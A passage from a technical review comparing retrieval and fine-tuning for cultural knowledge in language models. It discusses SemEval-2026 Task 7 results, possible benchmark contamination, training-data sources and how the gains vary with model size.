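A 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how retrieval performs without that preparation. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 62 teams that answered questions from an extended version of BLEnD, which added 17 combinations of language and region, such as Basque, Irish and Moroccan Arabic. Teams could use any system but could not use the test data to train or adjust it. For comparison, the organisers tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 with a simple prompt and no retrieval.

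Bogdanova, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FLANS at SemEval-2026 task 7*, mostly used small models that can run on a laptop. One version paired Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, with a store of about 700 Wikipedia extracts and 200 handwritten facts. Another combined web search with a 7-billion-weight Mistral model, or with a 67-billion-weight DeepSeek model for Chinese.

Retrieval didn't bring these small models close to GPT-4.1. On the new multiple-choice questions about Australia, the FLANS system scored 72% and GPT-4.1 scored 90%. For Ecuador the scores were 91% and 99%. The gap was wider on short-answer questions. For Australia, FLANS scored 36% on these and GPT-4.1 scored 72%.

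In preliminary tests, Bogdanova and colleagues also added their own store to the web search. Accuracy rose from 83% to 92% in Chinese but fell from 72% to 61% in Spanish. The exact percentages fit a test with 12 Chinese and 18 Spanish questions, which would make the gain one question and the loss two. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. With Gemma 3 and the same store, clearer instructions about the form of the answer and a request to analyse the question first raised the average for short answers from 16% to 44%. If a team changed its prompt and added retrieval at the same time, it could easily attribute an improvement like that to retrieval.

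Other teams that relied on retrieval, including Models Without Borders and Simorgh, also scored below the two simple baselines. Models Without Borders searched the web with attention to place and language, and Simorgh (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) adapted its retrieval method to the region in the question. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy in percent.

| System | Retrieval | Original BLEnD questions | New questions |
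|---|---|---|---|
| GUIR | no | 98.5 | 94.8 |
| Pinetree | no | 88.3 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 87.9 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3 | no | 85.1 | 89.6 |
| Models Without Borders | yes | 75.8 | 82.3 |
| Simorgh | yes | 74.1 | 77.0 |

This doesn't mean that retrieval lowered anyone's score, since the teams used different models and prompts. A better test is to run one system with and without retrieval, as the CultRAG team did. Ousidhoum and colleagues report that retrieval helped CultRAG on less well-represented cultures, including Ethiopia and Japan, but sometimes made it worse on the United Kingdom and the United States. That fits the Google results. If a model already answers most questions correctly, retrieval can fix only a few errors and could turn many correct answers into wrong ones.

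Large models with retrieval did well, though not clearly better than large models without it. *chengtang at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Tang, Meng and Jin, 2026) describes a system that gave Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 the relevant parts of a handwritten cultural knowledge base for each region. It scored 96.4% on multiple choice. GUIR's system scored 97.5% across 30 regions with a smaller GPT-5 model and no retrieval.

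In *king001 at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Jin, Meng and colleagues (2026) combined GPT-5.2 with a large store of cultural texts and won the short-answer track. On the new questions, however, their system averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 with nothing supplied. It scored 17 points higher than GPT-4.1 on Spanish questions about Ecuador and 10 points higher in Basque, but 14 points lower on Tamil questions about Singapore. Without a score for GPT-5.2 alone, we can't tell how much the store contributed.

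### Scores above 98%

Two teams passed 98% on the original multiple-choice questions, GUIR with 98.5% and uir-cis-7 with 98.2%. According to the organisers' descriptions, neither system used retrieval. GUIR had GPT-5-mini reason through each question, compared the answers across regions and took a majority vote where they were inconsistent. It then had three copies of a model debate the remaining errors. The uir-cis-7 system prompted a reasoning model to answer from the point of view of someone in the region. However, the team's own summary in *uir-cis-7 at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an official score of 89%, and it isn't clear why the two figures differ.

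BLEnD, including its test answers, had been public since 2024. Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that GPT-5 and Gemini were trained on it, so they base their main results on the new questions.

The scores give some support to this suspicion. GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and seven of the teams all scored about 3 to 6 points higher on the new multiple-choice questions than on the original ones, so the new questions were apparently easier. GUIR scored almost 4 points lower on the new questions, and uir-cis-7 also fell, to roughly 94%. If GUIR had followed the usual pattern, its 94.8% on the new questions would correspond to about 90% on the original ones, some 8 points below its actual score.

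The explanation could be repeated questions instead of leaked answers. The same question often appears several times in BLEnD with different options, and a system with access to the whole test can compare its answers across these versions. GUIR's voting may have worked partly in this way, and it would have helped less on the new questions if fewer of them were repeated. GUIR's short answers also show no sign of a leak. They scored 55.5% on the original questions and 54.4% on the new ones, whereas a model that had memorised BLEnD's answers should have done much better on the original set. However, GUIR may have used a different model for the short-answer track.

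The evidence is much stronger for king001's short answers. It scored between 94% and 100% in every region on the original questions, but 59.5% on the new ones. In Amharic it scored 97.8%, while GPT-4.1 scored 35.4%. Its scores in English and the local language differed by at most 0.6 points on the original questions, but by 16 points on the new questions about Morocco.

Scores that high are hard to reach under the competition's automatic scoring, because a correct answer in slightly different words can count as wrong. When GUIR had people check its Persian answers, they rated its accuracy 18 points higher than the automatic score. King001 scored 99.2% in Persian under automatic scoring, so its answers must have matched the wording of BLEnD's answer key almost every time. Even a system that knew Iranian customs very well would not match the wording that often without access to the key in some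 form. It is unclear whether the wording came from GPT-5.2's training or from the store of cultural texts, but in either case, the scores on the original questions don't show how well retrieval works on questions whose answers are not already public.

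## What does training on cultural data change, and how does it compare with retrieval?

Retrieval fails when the search misses the right passage. Training removes the need for a search, but the model must learn the fact well enough to use it in a new question. In studies from 2026, training on cultural data usually changed accuracy on cultural tests by a few points, sometimes downwards, whereas retrieval added 33 points on LatamQA. These figures come from different tests, and comparisons that use the same cultural knowledge for both methods are very hard to find.

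### How training changes the weights

A training example can start from a single custom. In *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) collected customs from social media, such as not tipping in Japan. They had a language model turn each custom into a question, in this case about which gesture expresses thanks in Japan. A developer could pair that question with the answer "Bow and say thank you, but don't leave a tip."

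During fine-tuning, the model computes a probability for each token of this answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss:

*loss = −Σ log p(next answer token | question, earlier answer tokens)*

If the model gives "don't" a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At 80%, it adds 0.2. Training reduces the loss, so it makes this answer more likely after this question. It may or may not help the model answer a different question, such as whether to leave change in an Osaka taxi.

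Continued pretraining uses the same formula on raw text, such as an encyclopedia article about Japanese restaurants. The text isn't divided into a question and an answer, so every token counts towards the loss. Ovadia and colleagues note that developers usually make smaller adjustments at each step than in the original training, to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities.

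Many cultural studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix *W*,

*new W = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A*

where *B* has only *r* columns, *A* has only *r* rows, and *α* is a fixed number that scales the addition. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, set *r* to 16. In Llama-2 7B, one of their models, a typical matrix of this kind has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together have 131,072. They adapted two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, so training adjusted about 8.4 million numbers and left nearly 7 billion unchanged. This saves a great deal of memory. It also restricts how the model can change, though a small addition can still affect every answer.

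A model can memorize its training examples without learning much else. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's commercial services to train five models on recent news and on facts about invented people. After 30 passes through the data, the OpenAI models answered the training questions almost perfectly. But a model that had learned that someone weighs 126 pounds often could not tell whether that person weighs more than 150. On yes/no questions of this kind, the largest improvement was from 38% to 45%.

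Across all five models, accuracy on reworded or derived questions averaged 37% for new facts and 19% for updated ones. Google's two models lower these averages because they barely learned the training examples. All five models are two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But the distinction between learning the training examples and answering reworded or derived questions still matters for any cultural test whose questions resemble the training data.

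One remedy is to express each fact in many ways. When Ovadia and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of news passages, accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. A developer would have to create those paraphrases for rare customs.

### Where the training data come from

Some early cultural training data came from surveys. CultureLLM, a 2024 system, started with the World Values Survey, an international poll about people's beliefs, and generated more examples from it. Such surveys can show how important religion is to people in a country, but not whether a guest there should finish the food on the plate.

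CultureBank is closer to daily life. Shi and colleagues gathered 720,000 English comments from TikTok posts with hashtags such as "cultureshock", used language models to extract the customs mentioned, and grouped similar ones. They dropped groups with fewer than five comments and recorded how many commenters agreed with each custom. This produced about 12,000 customs, and Reddit supplied another 11,000. The comments over-represent whatever surprises people who post in English. Annotators checked whether they could trace a sample of the customs online, which is a weaker test than checking whether they are true.

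*C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Wikipedia instead and found cultural topics in it automatically. An embedding model turns articles in several languages into vectors. Articles on mathematics lie close together whatever their language, while those on the Chinese *jianghu*, a social and moral world outside official society, lie mainly among other Chinese articles. The method therefore groups nearby articles and keeps groups of at least five in which more than 80% are in one language. Because it selects topics by language, which only roughly matches culture, it could not separate Argentine customs from Spanish ones, for instance.

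Zeng and colleagues then gave topics from each group to a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, which wrote 50,000 training examples. They used these examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, and trained the same model on CultureLLM's and CultureBank's data for comparison. The table shows baseline accuracy in percent, then the points gained or lost. CultureScope is a test of English-speaking, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures.

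| Training data | CulturalBench-Hard | CultureScope | SAGE | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 34.75 | 80.64 | 93.19 | 77.12 |
| CultureLLM | +4.24 | −2.89 | −3.17 | −2.37 |
| CultureBank | +5.38 | +1.92 | +3.04 | +0.63 |
| C-Mining | +6.03 | +2.01 | +3.40 | +3.82 |

C-Mining raised accuracy on CulturalBench-Hard, a set of 1,228 difficult true/false items, from 34.75% to 40.78%, which removed 9% of the errors. On BLEnD, it raised accuracy from 77.12% to 80.94%, which removed 17% of the errors. Zeng and colleagues give the BLEnD gain as 3.13 points in their text, but their scores differ by 3.82 points.

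BLEnD is also the only test on which C-Mining clearly beat CultureBank. C-Mining's lead on CulturalBench-Hard is about eight questions. The survey data helped on that test but lowered accuracy on the other three, perhaps because knowing what people believe helps little with questions about what they eat or do.

The SAGE scores here are very hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Guo and colleagues measured 11% in Chinese for Qwen2.5-14B with nothing supplied, but here a model half that size starts at 93%. The two teams must have prompted or scored the test differently. This strengthens the suspicion that SAGE's low baselines, and therefore part of the large gains from explaining a concept, were due more to the form of the answers than to missing knowledge.

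Practice with the question format could also explain some of C-Mining's gains, because its training examples include multiple-choice questions and judgements about norms. Zeng and colleagues in effect tested this by fine-tuning a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on examples about randomly chosen Wikipedia topics. This produced about half of C-Mining's gain on CultureScope and 70% of its gain on SAGE. On CulturalBench-Hard and BLEnD, the random topics lowered accuracy by more than a point, while C-Mining raised it by 2 to 3 points. The choice of topics therefore mattered much more on these two tests than on CultureScope and SAGE.

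### What the model forgets

Selecting the cultural part of an ordinary training set worked much less well. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million texts by cultural content, subject, task, place and language. The model tagged 65% of a web collection for pretraining as cultural, but only 12% of a fine-tuning set and under 1% of a set for training models to reason. The real decline is probably smaller, because they gave the model whole documents from the web collection but short prompts from the later stages, and longer texts have more chances to mention something cultural.

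Sahu and colleagues then fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on the 15% of a general training set that was cultural data. Accuracy on NormAd rose by only 0.2 points, from 70.8%, and accuracy on BLEnD fell by 0.8 points. The model's score on school mathematics problems in several languages dropped from 60.1% to 55.1%, and its score on a general-knowledge test dropped from 53.5% to 51.9%.

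The training data may be the cause. Sahu and colleagues made the full set of 3.1 million examples by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages, so the 475,000 cultural examples probably come from only about 7,000 different prompts. Many of the cultural examples also may not have taught a custom. One example that the tagger counted as cultural is a request to translate a title about a knight's final confrontation into Brazilian Portuguese.

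In a second experiment, Sahu and colleagues kept the whole training set and added the tags between the prompt and the answer. They left many tags out at random so that the model would not depend on them. Compared with the same training without tags, accuracy on NormAd rose from 65.4% to 73.4%. General knowledge scores rose by 2.3 points, mathematics scores did not change, and BLEnD scores fell by 1 point.

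The tags name a place or subject but don't describe any customs, so the 8-point gain can't come from new cultural facts. More likely, the model learned to identify the relevant country and topic before answering, which helped it use what it already knew. The gains of 8 and 0.2 points are not directly comparable because the tagging experiment began with a version of Tiny Aya that had not been fine-tuned, while Tiny Aya Global had already been trained on a larger and better-chosen mix of data.

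Training on cultural data doesn't always make a model forget what it knew. After C-Mining's training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.6% on the same general-knowledge test, compared with 54.3% before. But Zeng and colleagues don't report mathematics scores, and Tiny Aya's largest loss was in mathematics.

### Carrying over to other tasks

If training gave a model a broader grasp of a culture, it should also help with tasks that the training data did not cover. CultureBank offers weak evidence of this. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral and tested it on whether one statement follows from another, as judged by American or Indian annotators. Its scores rose from 59.9 to 61.5 for the United States and from 60.8 to 61.3 for India. Another version, which learned from pairs of better and worse answers, did best on CultureBank's own test but scored below the original model on this one, with 56.3 for the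 United States and 55.4 for India.

Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested whether training on Arab culture would help models interpret Arabic proverbs and idioms, which draw on shared customs. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion weights on 1,000 examples from either ArabCulture or Palm, two cultural datasets. Accuracy on 150 Egyptian idioms rose by about 1 point on average, and accuracy on 198 proverbs fell slightly. None of these changes was statistically significant.

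The averages combine losses in some models with gains in others. Training on Palm lowered proverb accuracy by 3.7 points in ALLaM and 3.0 in Fanar, two models built for Arabic, while Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B improved slightly. Attia and colleagues suggest that the Arabic models already knew most of what the cultural data contained, so training on a small, narrow dataset could only disrupt what they had learned.

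Training on poetry raised idiom accuracy by 2.3 points, or three or four idioms (p = 0.021). This was the study's only significant average gain. The study compared five kinds of training data on three tests, so even if none of the 15 combinations had any real effect, there would be about a 27% chance of at least one result this strong, assuming the comparisons are independent.

A comparison group in this study raises more doubt about cultural training. Attia and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 980 questions about Arabic language and grammar. All four models then scored higher on a test of Arab culture, by 2.4 points on average, whereas neither cultural dataset changed the average by more than half a point. The test had only 180 questions, so this could be chance. Or the models' main difficulty may have been understanding the Arabic, in which case a gain on a cultural test need not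 reflect cultural learning.

Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, tested whether a dataset's properties can predict how well it will work as training data. They measured properties such as variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning in 9 to 13 datasets each for Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, then fine-tuned three models on each dataset. They found no property that predicted cultural performance across models and languages.

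They also trained models on examples that scored high or low on a combination of these properties, and compared them with models trained on random examples. For Arabic, examples that scored high on the most promising combination helped in 9 of 15 cases, but low-scoring examples helped in 8 of 15, which is odd if the combination measures quality. Developers also can't assume that data that improves one model will improve another. One selection from an Arabic dataset raised a DeepSeek model's average score by 12% of the range of scores observed on the tests, but lowered a Llama model's by 11%.

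### Carrying over to other languages

A model may learn a custom in one language and be unable to use it in another. To study this, Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters from scratch on English Wikipedia, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. They then continued its pretraining in Korean, Chinese, Tibetan or Mongolian.

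For each language, the researchers trained two versions of a model on the same text, which included sentences with English translations. In one version's training data, each sentence appeared next to its translation, which helps a model connect the languages. In the other's, the two appeared separately. If the first version answers questions about the culture more accurately, the difference should come from knowledge transferred between languages, not from better command of the language.

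Knowledge seemed to transfer in both directions between English and both Korean and Chinese. For Tibetan and Mongolian, it transferred mainly into English. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how often each fact appears. Facts about Tibetan culture were about 60 times as frequent per document in the Tibetan text as in English Wikipedia, while facts about Chinese culture were about equally frequent in the Chinese text and English Wikipedia. Facts that transferred from English appeared in 9.0 English documents on average, compared with 4.2 for all the facts tested.

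The frequency explanation is plausible, but the accuracy results offer only weak support for it. On Korean questions, accuracy stayed between about 23% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With 276 to 598 questions per culture, gaps of one or two points could be noise. Larger models may also connect languages better. If the pattern holds, training in English on a few articles about Tibetan customs would do little to help someone who asks about them in Tibetan.

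### Training against retrieval

Studies outside the cultural field have compared training with retrieval more directly. Ovadia and colleagues found early evidence in favour of retrieval. They tested three models with about 7 billion weights on 910 questions about events in the United States in late 2023, after the models' training data ended. Their "fine-tuning" was continued pretraining on Wikipedia passages about those events, and the retrieval system searched the same passages.

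The table shows accuracy in percent for the two models that also appear in Yang and colleagues' later study, which used events from 2024.

| Events and model | Nothing | Training on raw text | Training on questions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Mistral-7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | – | 87.5 |
| 2023, Llama-2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | – | 58.5 |
| 2024, Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 81.3 | 65.4 |
| 2024, Llama-2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 83.2 | 67.2 |

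Training on raw text did little in either study, and on the 2023 events it made Llama-2 less accurate than guessing. Training on ten paraphrases of each passage raised Mistral's score to 58.8%, still 29 points below retrieval. Mistral scored 83.0% with both methods combined, less than with retrieval alone. These questions favored retrieval, however, because each came from one passage in the store. On five academic subjects from a standard test, where retrieval didn't have that advantage, it still beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons, but usually by less than 10 points.

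Yang and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained on questions and answers. The questions were multi-hop, meaning that answering them requires combining several facts. Two language models wrote questions about the same passages, one set for training and the other for testing. The test questions were new, but many were probably about facts that the training questions had covered. This is a legitimate way to supply knowledge, since the retrieval system could also search for those facts, but it requires someone to know in advance which facts users will ask about.

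Much of training's advantage over retrieval probably comes from practice at answering multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues trained an additional component to choose among the options, while the models with retrieval had to give the right letter without such training. The same kind of training on science questions raised Mistral's accuracy from about 35% to 80% on science questions it had not seen. Many of those must have involved facts missing from the training questions, so the model had presumably become better at choosing answers as well as learning science. A fairer comparison would also train the retrieval models on unrelated multiple-choice questions.

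More recent evidence suggests that models can store new facts in their weights fairly reliably, though less reliably than a good search can find them. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested models on facts they did not already have. When the facts were only in the weights, a model with 1.7 billion weights answered 82% correctly and one with 4 billion answered 90%. Retrieval from a clean list of single sentences reached 97% to 99%, and combining the two methods reached 98% to 99%.

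Training was more useful when an answer depended on two facts. With 200,000 irrelevant sentences in the store, a keyword search found what was needed for 68% of these questions. A model with the facts in its weights answered 96% of them after receiving one relevant sentence. Some cultural questions also depend on two facts. A model can explain why the two co-workers in the IndoCulture item cannot marry only if it connects their mothers' shared surname with a rule about kinship, and a search for "co-workers" and "marriage" might find neither.

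Retrieval is also easier to update than training. If an entry in a retrieval store is wrong or out of date, an editor can quickly change it without affecting the model's other skills, such as mathematics. Correcting a custom stored in the model's weights takes more training, which risks making the model forget other things. However, a trained model needs no search and can use a shorter prompt. In *In-Cell Learning*, prompts averaged 75 tokens without retrieval and 90 to 827 with it.

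None of these studies gives the same model the same cultural facts through both training and retrieval. The closest comparison is CultureBank, which is almost certainly the source of the 23,000 TikTok and Reddit practices in Google's knowledge base. Retrieval from that knowledge base brought no significant gain on BLEnD, and training Qwen2.5-7B on CultureBank added 0.6 points. The models differed and Google's knowledge base held much other material, but the most likely reason for both results is that CultureBank contains few of the answers to BLEnD's questions, in which case it hardly mattered whether the data was used for training or retrieval.

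LatamQA would allow a proper test, since each question comes from a known Wikipedia article. Researchers could take the small model that Poulenard and colleagues tested and train it on paraphrases of the articles or on other questions about them. They could then give it only the question and see how close it comes to its score with retrieval. Training a separate copy on questions about unrelated articles would show how much of the gain came only from practice at answering questions.

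## Do larger models gain more or less?

In some studies, small models gain most from supplied knowledge, apparently because they lack more of the facts. In others, larger models gain most, apparently because they are better at using what they read. Mid-sized models may therefore gain most overall, since they can use a text but still lack many of the facts. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because some of the largest recorded gains probably went to models that were struggling with the test's format.

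### Rare facts

The argument that small models gain more began with research on general facts, not culture. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues turned entries from Wikidata, a public database, into 14,000 questions, such as who directed a certain film. They used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was, and tested ten models, ranging from one with 1.3 billion weights to OpenAI's GPT-3.

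Larger models scored higher overall, mostly because they did better on questions about well-known subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least-known subjects, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Retrieval improved accuracy on these questions much more than size did. With one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph, a model with 2.7 billion weights beat GPT-3 without one.

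Retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy by only 7 points across all the questions. Mallen and colleagues also report how retrieval changed the model's answers, which few studies do.

| GPT-3's answer without and with the paragraph | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 24% | 83% |
| Right, then wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong, then right | 17% | 88% |
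| Wrong, then wrong | 49% | 11% |

GPT-3's uptake was therefore 26% (17 of 66), and it lost 29% of its right answers (10 of 34) when given the added paragraph. Both figures mostly reflect the search, which found a paragraph containing the answer for only 42% of questions. GPT-3 corrected about 74% of its errors and lost 7% of its right answers when the paragraph contained the answer, compared with 4% and 68% when it didn't.

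Retrieving only for less well-known subjects raised GPT-3's accuracy to 46.5%, 5.3 points better than any method that treated every question alike. Small models benefited much less from this selectivity, because they had too little knowledge for skipping retrieval to help very often. Mallen and colleagues left open whether any of these findings apply to commonsense knowledge, which is closer to most cultural norms than facts such as who directed a film.

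### A knowledge graph for models up to 9 billion weights

In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write if–then statements about daily life in China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt, and link them into chains. One chain about Indonesia leads from looking for breakfast to eating *lontong* (rice cake) and then finding *soto ayam* (chicken soup). For each question in IndoCulture or ArabCulture, they retrieved either the five most similar statements or one chain and added the text to the prompt. Since GPT-4o had written all the statements and chains, the study in effect tested whether smaller models can use a larger model's knowledge.

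The results table lists 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, although the paper's text mentions 13. Nine of the 12 are base models, which have only learned to predict text, and three are instruction-tuned models, which have also learned to follow requests. Tonga and colleagues conclude that smaller or base models benefit most. The next table shows accuracy on ArabCulture, in percent, for nine of the models when the added statements were in Arabic.

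| Model | Nothing | Statements | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.3 | 34.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.4 | 48.3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.5 | 45.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 59.6 | 10.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 34.9 | 35.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 34.5 | 34.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 48.7 | 50.8 | 2.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 49.3 | 37.2 | −12.1 |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 57.3 | 42.9 | −14.4 |

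These results don't support the claim about size. The largest Qwen base model gained the most, while the smallest Qwen model and five other base models, including the three not shown, stayed near the 33% expected from guessing. The six base models with up to 3 billion weights gained 3.2 points on average, and the three larger ones gained 3.5. On IndoCulture, the smaller models gained slightly more (1.5 points against 0.9), but only because Llama3.2-1B rose from 46.9% to 53.4%.

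The difference between base and instruction-tuned models is clearer. Tonga and colleagues suggest that the larger instruction-tuned models already had general cultural knowledge, so the extra text made less difference. That could explain a small gain but hardly a loss of 14 points. More likely, the longer prompt disrupted the form of the models' answers.

When the prompt asked them to reason step by step first, all three scored between 34.2% and 34.4% on ArabCulture, about what a model would get by always answering with the same letter. In free writing, the same Llama model benefited from the graph. Raters scored the cultural relevance of its English stories about Egypt at 6.3 out of 10 without a chain and 8.7 with one.

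Even Qwen2.5-7B's 10-point gain may have little to do with cultural facts. The graph covers only one of ArabCulture's 13 countries, Egypt. Native speakers judged 57% of the English statements about Egypt to be specific to that country, but only 13% of the Arabic ones. Yet the Arabic statements raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 10.3 points, compared with 4.3 for the English ones. Perhaps the Arabic text helped mainly by providing examples in the language of the questions.

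### Questions about pictures

Studies of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, cover a much wider range of sizes. In *RAVENEA*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked 17 such models multiple-choice questions about pictures from eight countries. They also trained and compared several search methods to find a relevant Wikipedia article. The table shows accuracy in percent for four model families, each in at least two sizes. "Weak search" is the method with the lowest average accuracy. It ranked a relevant article first 40% of the time, compared with 72% for the best method.

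| Model | Nothing | Weak search | Best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.8 | 60.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.7 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 81.3 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| InternVL3-2B | 64.1 | 65.1 | 76.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 71.3 | 67.9 | 81.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 84.2 | 80.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 62.7 | 58.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 65.1 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.3 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
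| Gemma3-4B | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.9 |
| Gemma3-27B | 79.4 | 75.6 | 79.9 |

With the best search, the table's seven models with up to 8 billion weights gained 11.4 points on average, and its four larger ones gained 0.9. GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not published, lost half a point. But LLaVA-OV-7B, a small model that is not in the table, fell from 62.7% to 50.2%. In a fifth family, DeepSeek-VL2, the larger of the two versions gained 6.2 points and the smaller gained 0.9.

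Qwen3-VL-2B gained the most, 31.6 points, but its baseline was 26 points below that of InternVL3-2B, a model of the same size. The weak search raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy by 22.5 points, although it lowered the average across all 17 models. Most of Qwen3-VL-2B's gain therefore didn't depend on getting a good article, and some of it may have come from answering in the right form.

The weak search can serve as a rough control for the effect of adding any text. Moving from the weak search to the best one added 8.2 points for the smaller models and 4.6 for the larger ones. The smaller models still gained more, but by 3.6 points instead of more than 10. The percentages are consistent with a test of 209 questions, where one answer is worth about half a point, so small differences between models may be noise.

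In *M4-RAG*, Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in models with 3 to 72 billion weights, tested on questions about pictures of food and other cultural subjects. Searching with both the picture and the question helped the smaller models, but the largest did about as well or better without searching. All the models did best when given a text known to be relevant, so the large ones could still benefit from supplied knowledge. For one of the two test sets, though, this was a very generous form of help, because another model had written the text after seeing the right answer.

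### When larger models gain more

The evidence that larger models gain more comes mainly from tasks that require applying a rule. On NormAd, stating the rule barely helped the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, while the 13-billion-parameter version gained 21 points. In SAGE, supplying cultural knowledge reduced errors by the smallest percentage for the two small Llama models.

*CultureForest* (2026) tests this over more model sizes. Each question describes a situation governed by three norms from the Cultural Atlas, and in one version the model judges whether each of four possible responses is appropriate. The researchers put the three norms in the prompt for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, starting at 0.8 billion weights, and for leading commercial models. The gain grew with size at first within the Qwen family, then levelled off.

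The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion weights, did barely better on questions whose norms they mostly recognised than on other questions. A clear difference appeared only at 4 billion weights. Small models may therefore struggle to apply a norm whether it comes from the prompt or from their weights.

The scoring probably exaggerates the advantage of size, because a question counts as correct only if all four judgements are right. If the judgements are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the score is *p*⁴. Raising *p* from 50% to 60% adds 7 points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 25. A small and a large model could therefore improve equally on each judgement and still have very different gains in score. CultureLens, which used only two options per question, found smaller gains in the larger models it tested.

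### Fine-tuning at two sizes

The main fine-tuning comparison comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*. Their system, CultureManager, searches the web for material about a culture and uses GPT-4o to turn it into training examples in the format of the intended task. It then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each culture. They compared it with two simpler methods: training on World Values Survey answers and training on CultureLLM's data.

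The tasks were detecting hate speech and offensive language in Arabic, and racism and threats in Bengali. The table shows the average F1 score for each language, on a scale from 0 to 100, for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model flagged.

| Training | Arabic, 8B | Arabic, 70B | Bengali, 8B | Bengali, 70B |
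|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 65.1 | 48.2 | 33.0 |
| Survey answers | 43.0 | 63.3 | 49.2 | 37.2 |
| CultureLLM | 49.7 | 62.8 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
| CultureManager | 57.2 | 67.6 | 51.5 | 50.7 |

The simpler methods lowered the larger model's Arabic average by about 2 points but raised its Bengali average by 4 and 8 points. CultureManager raised all four averages, and its gains followed the starting score much more closely than model size. The smaller model gained 26 points in Arabic, where it started at 31, and the larger model gained 18 in Bengali, where it started at 33. The other two gains were about 3 points each.

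The small model may have started with a low score for offensive Arabic because it needed clearer instructions about what to flag, rather than because it lacked knowledge. A prompt telling it to consider cultural context, without any training, raised its score from 38.7 to 76.2, higher than CultureManager's 69.4. The two Llamas also differ in release (3.1 and 3.3) as well as size. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the larger model's scores vary between runs, so its 2-point losses in Arabic may not be meaningful.

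### A formula for the gain

A simple formula can reconcile most of these findings. Let *a* be baseline accuracy, *u* the uptake, and *h* the share of originally correct answers that the added text spoils. Then

*gain = (1 − a) × u − a × h*

The first term is the share of all questions where the text turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the second is the share where it turns a right answer into a wrong one. For GPT-3's results in Mallen and colleagues' study, the formula gives 0.66 × 0.26 − 0.34 × 0.29, a gain of about 7 percentage points. The next table applies the formula to three invented models.

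| Invented model | Baseline (*a*) | Uptake (*u*) | Spoiled (*h*) | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35% | 30% | 5% | 17.8 | 27% |
| Medium | 55% | 80% | 5% | 33.3 | 74% |
| Large | 90% | 90% | 3% | 6.3 | 63% |

The medium model gains more than the small or large one, so whether larger models appear to gain more or less depends on which sizes a researcher tests. The large model uses the supplied text best, but it has few errors left to correct.

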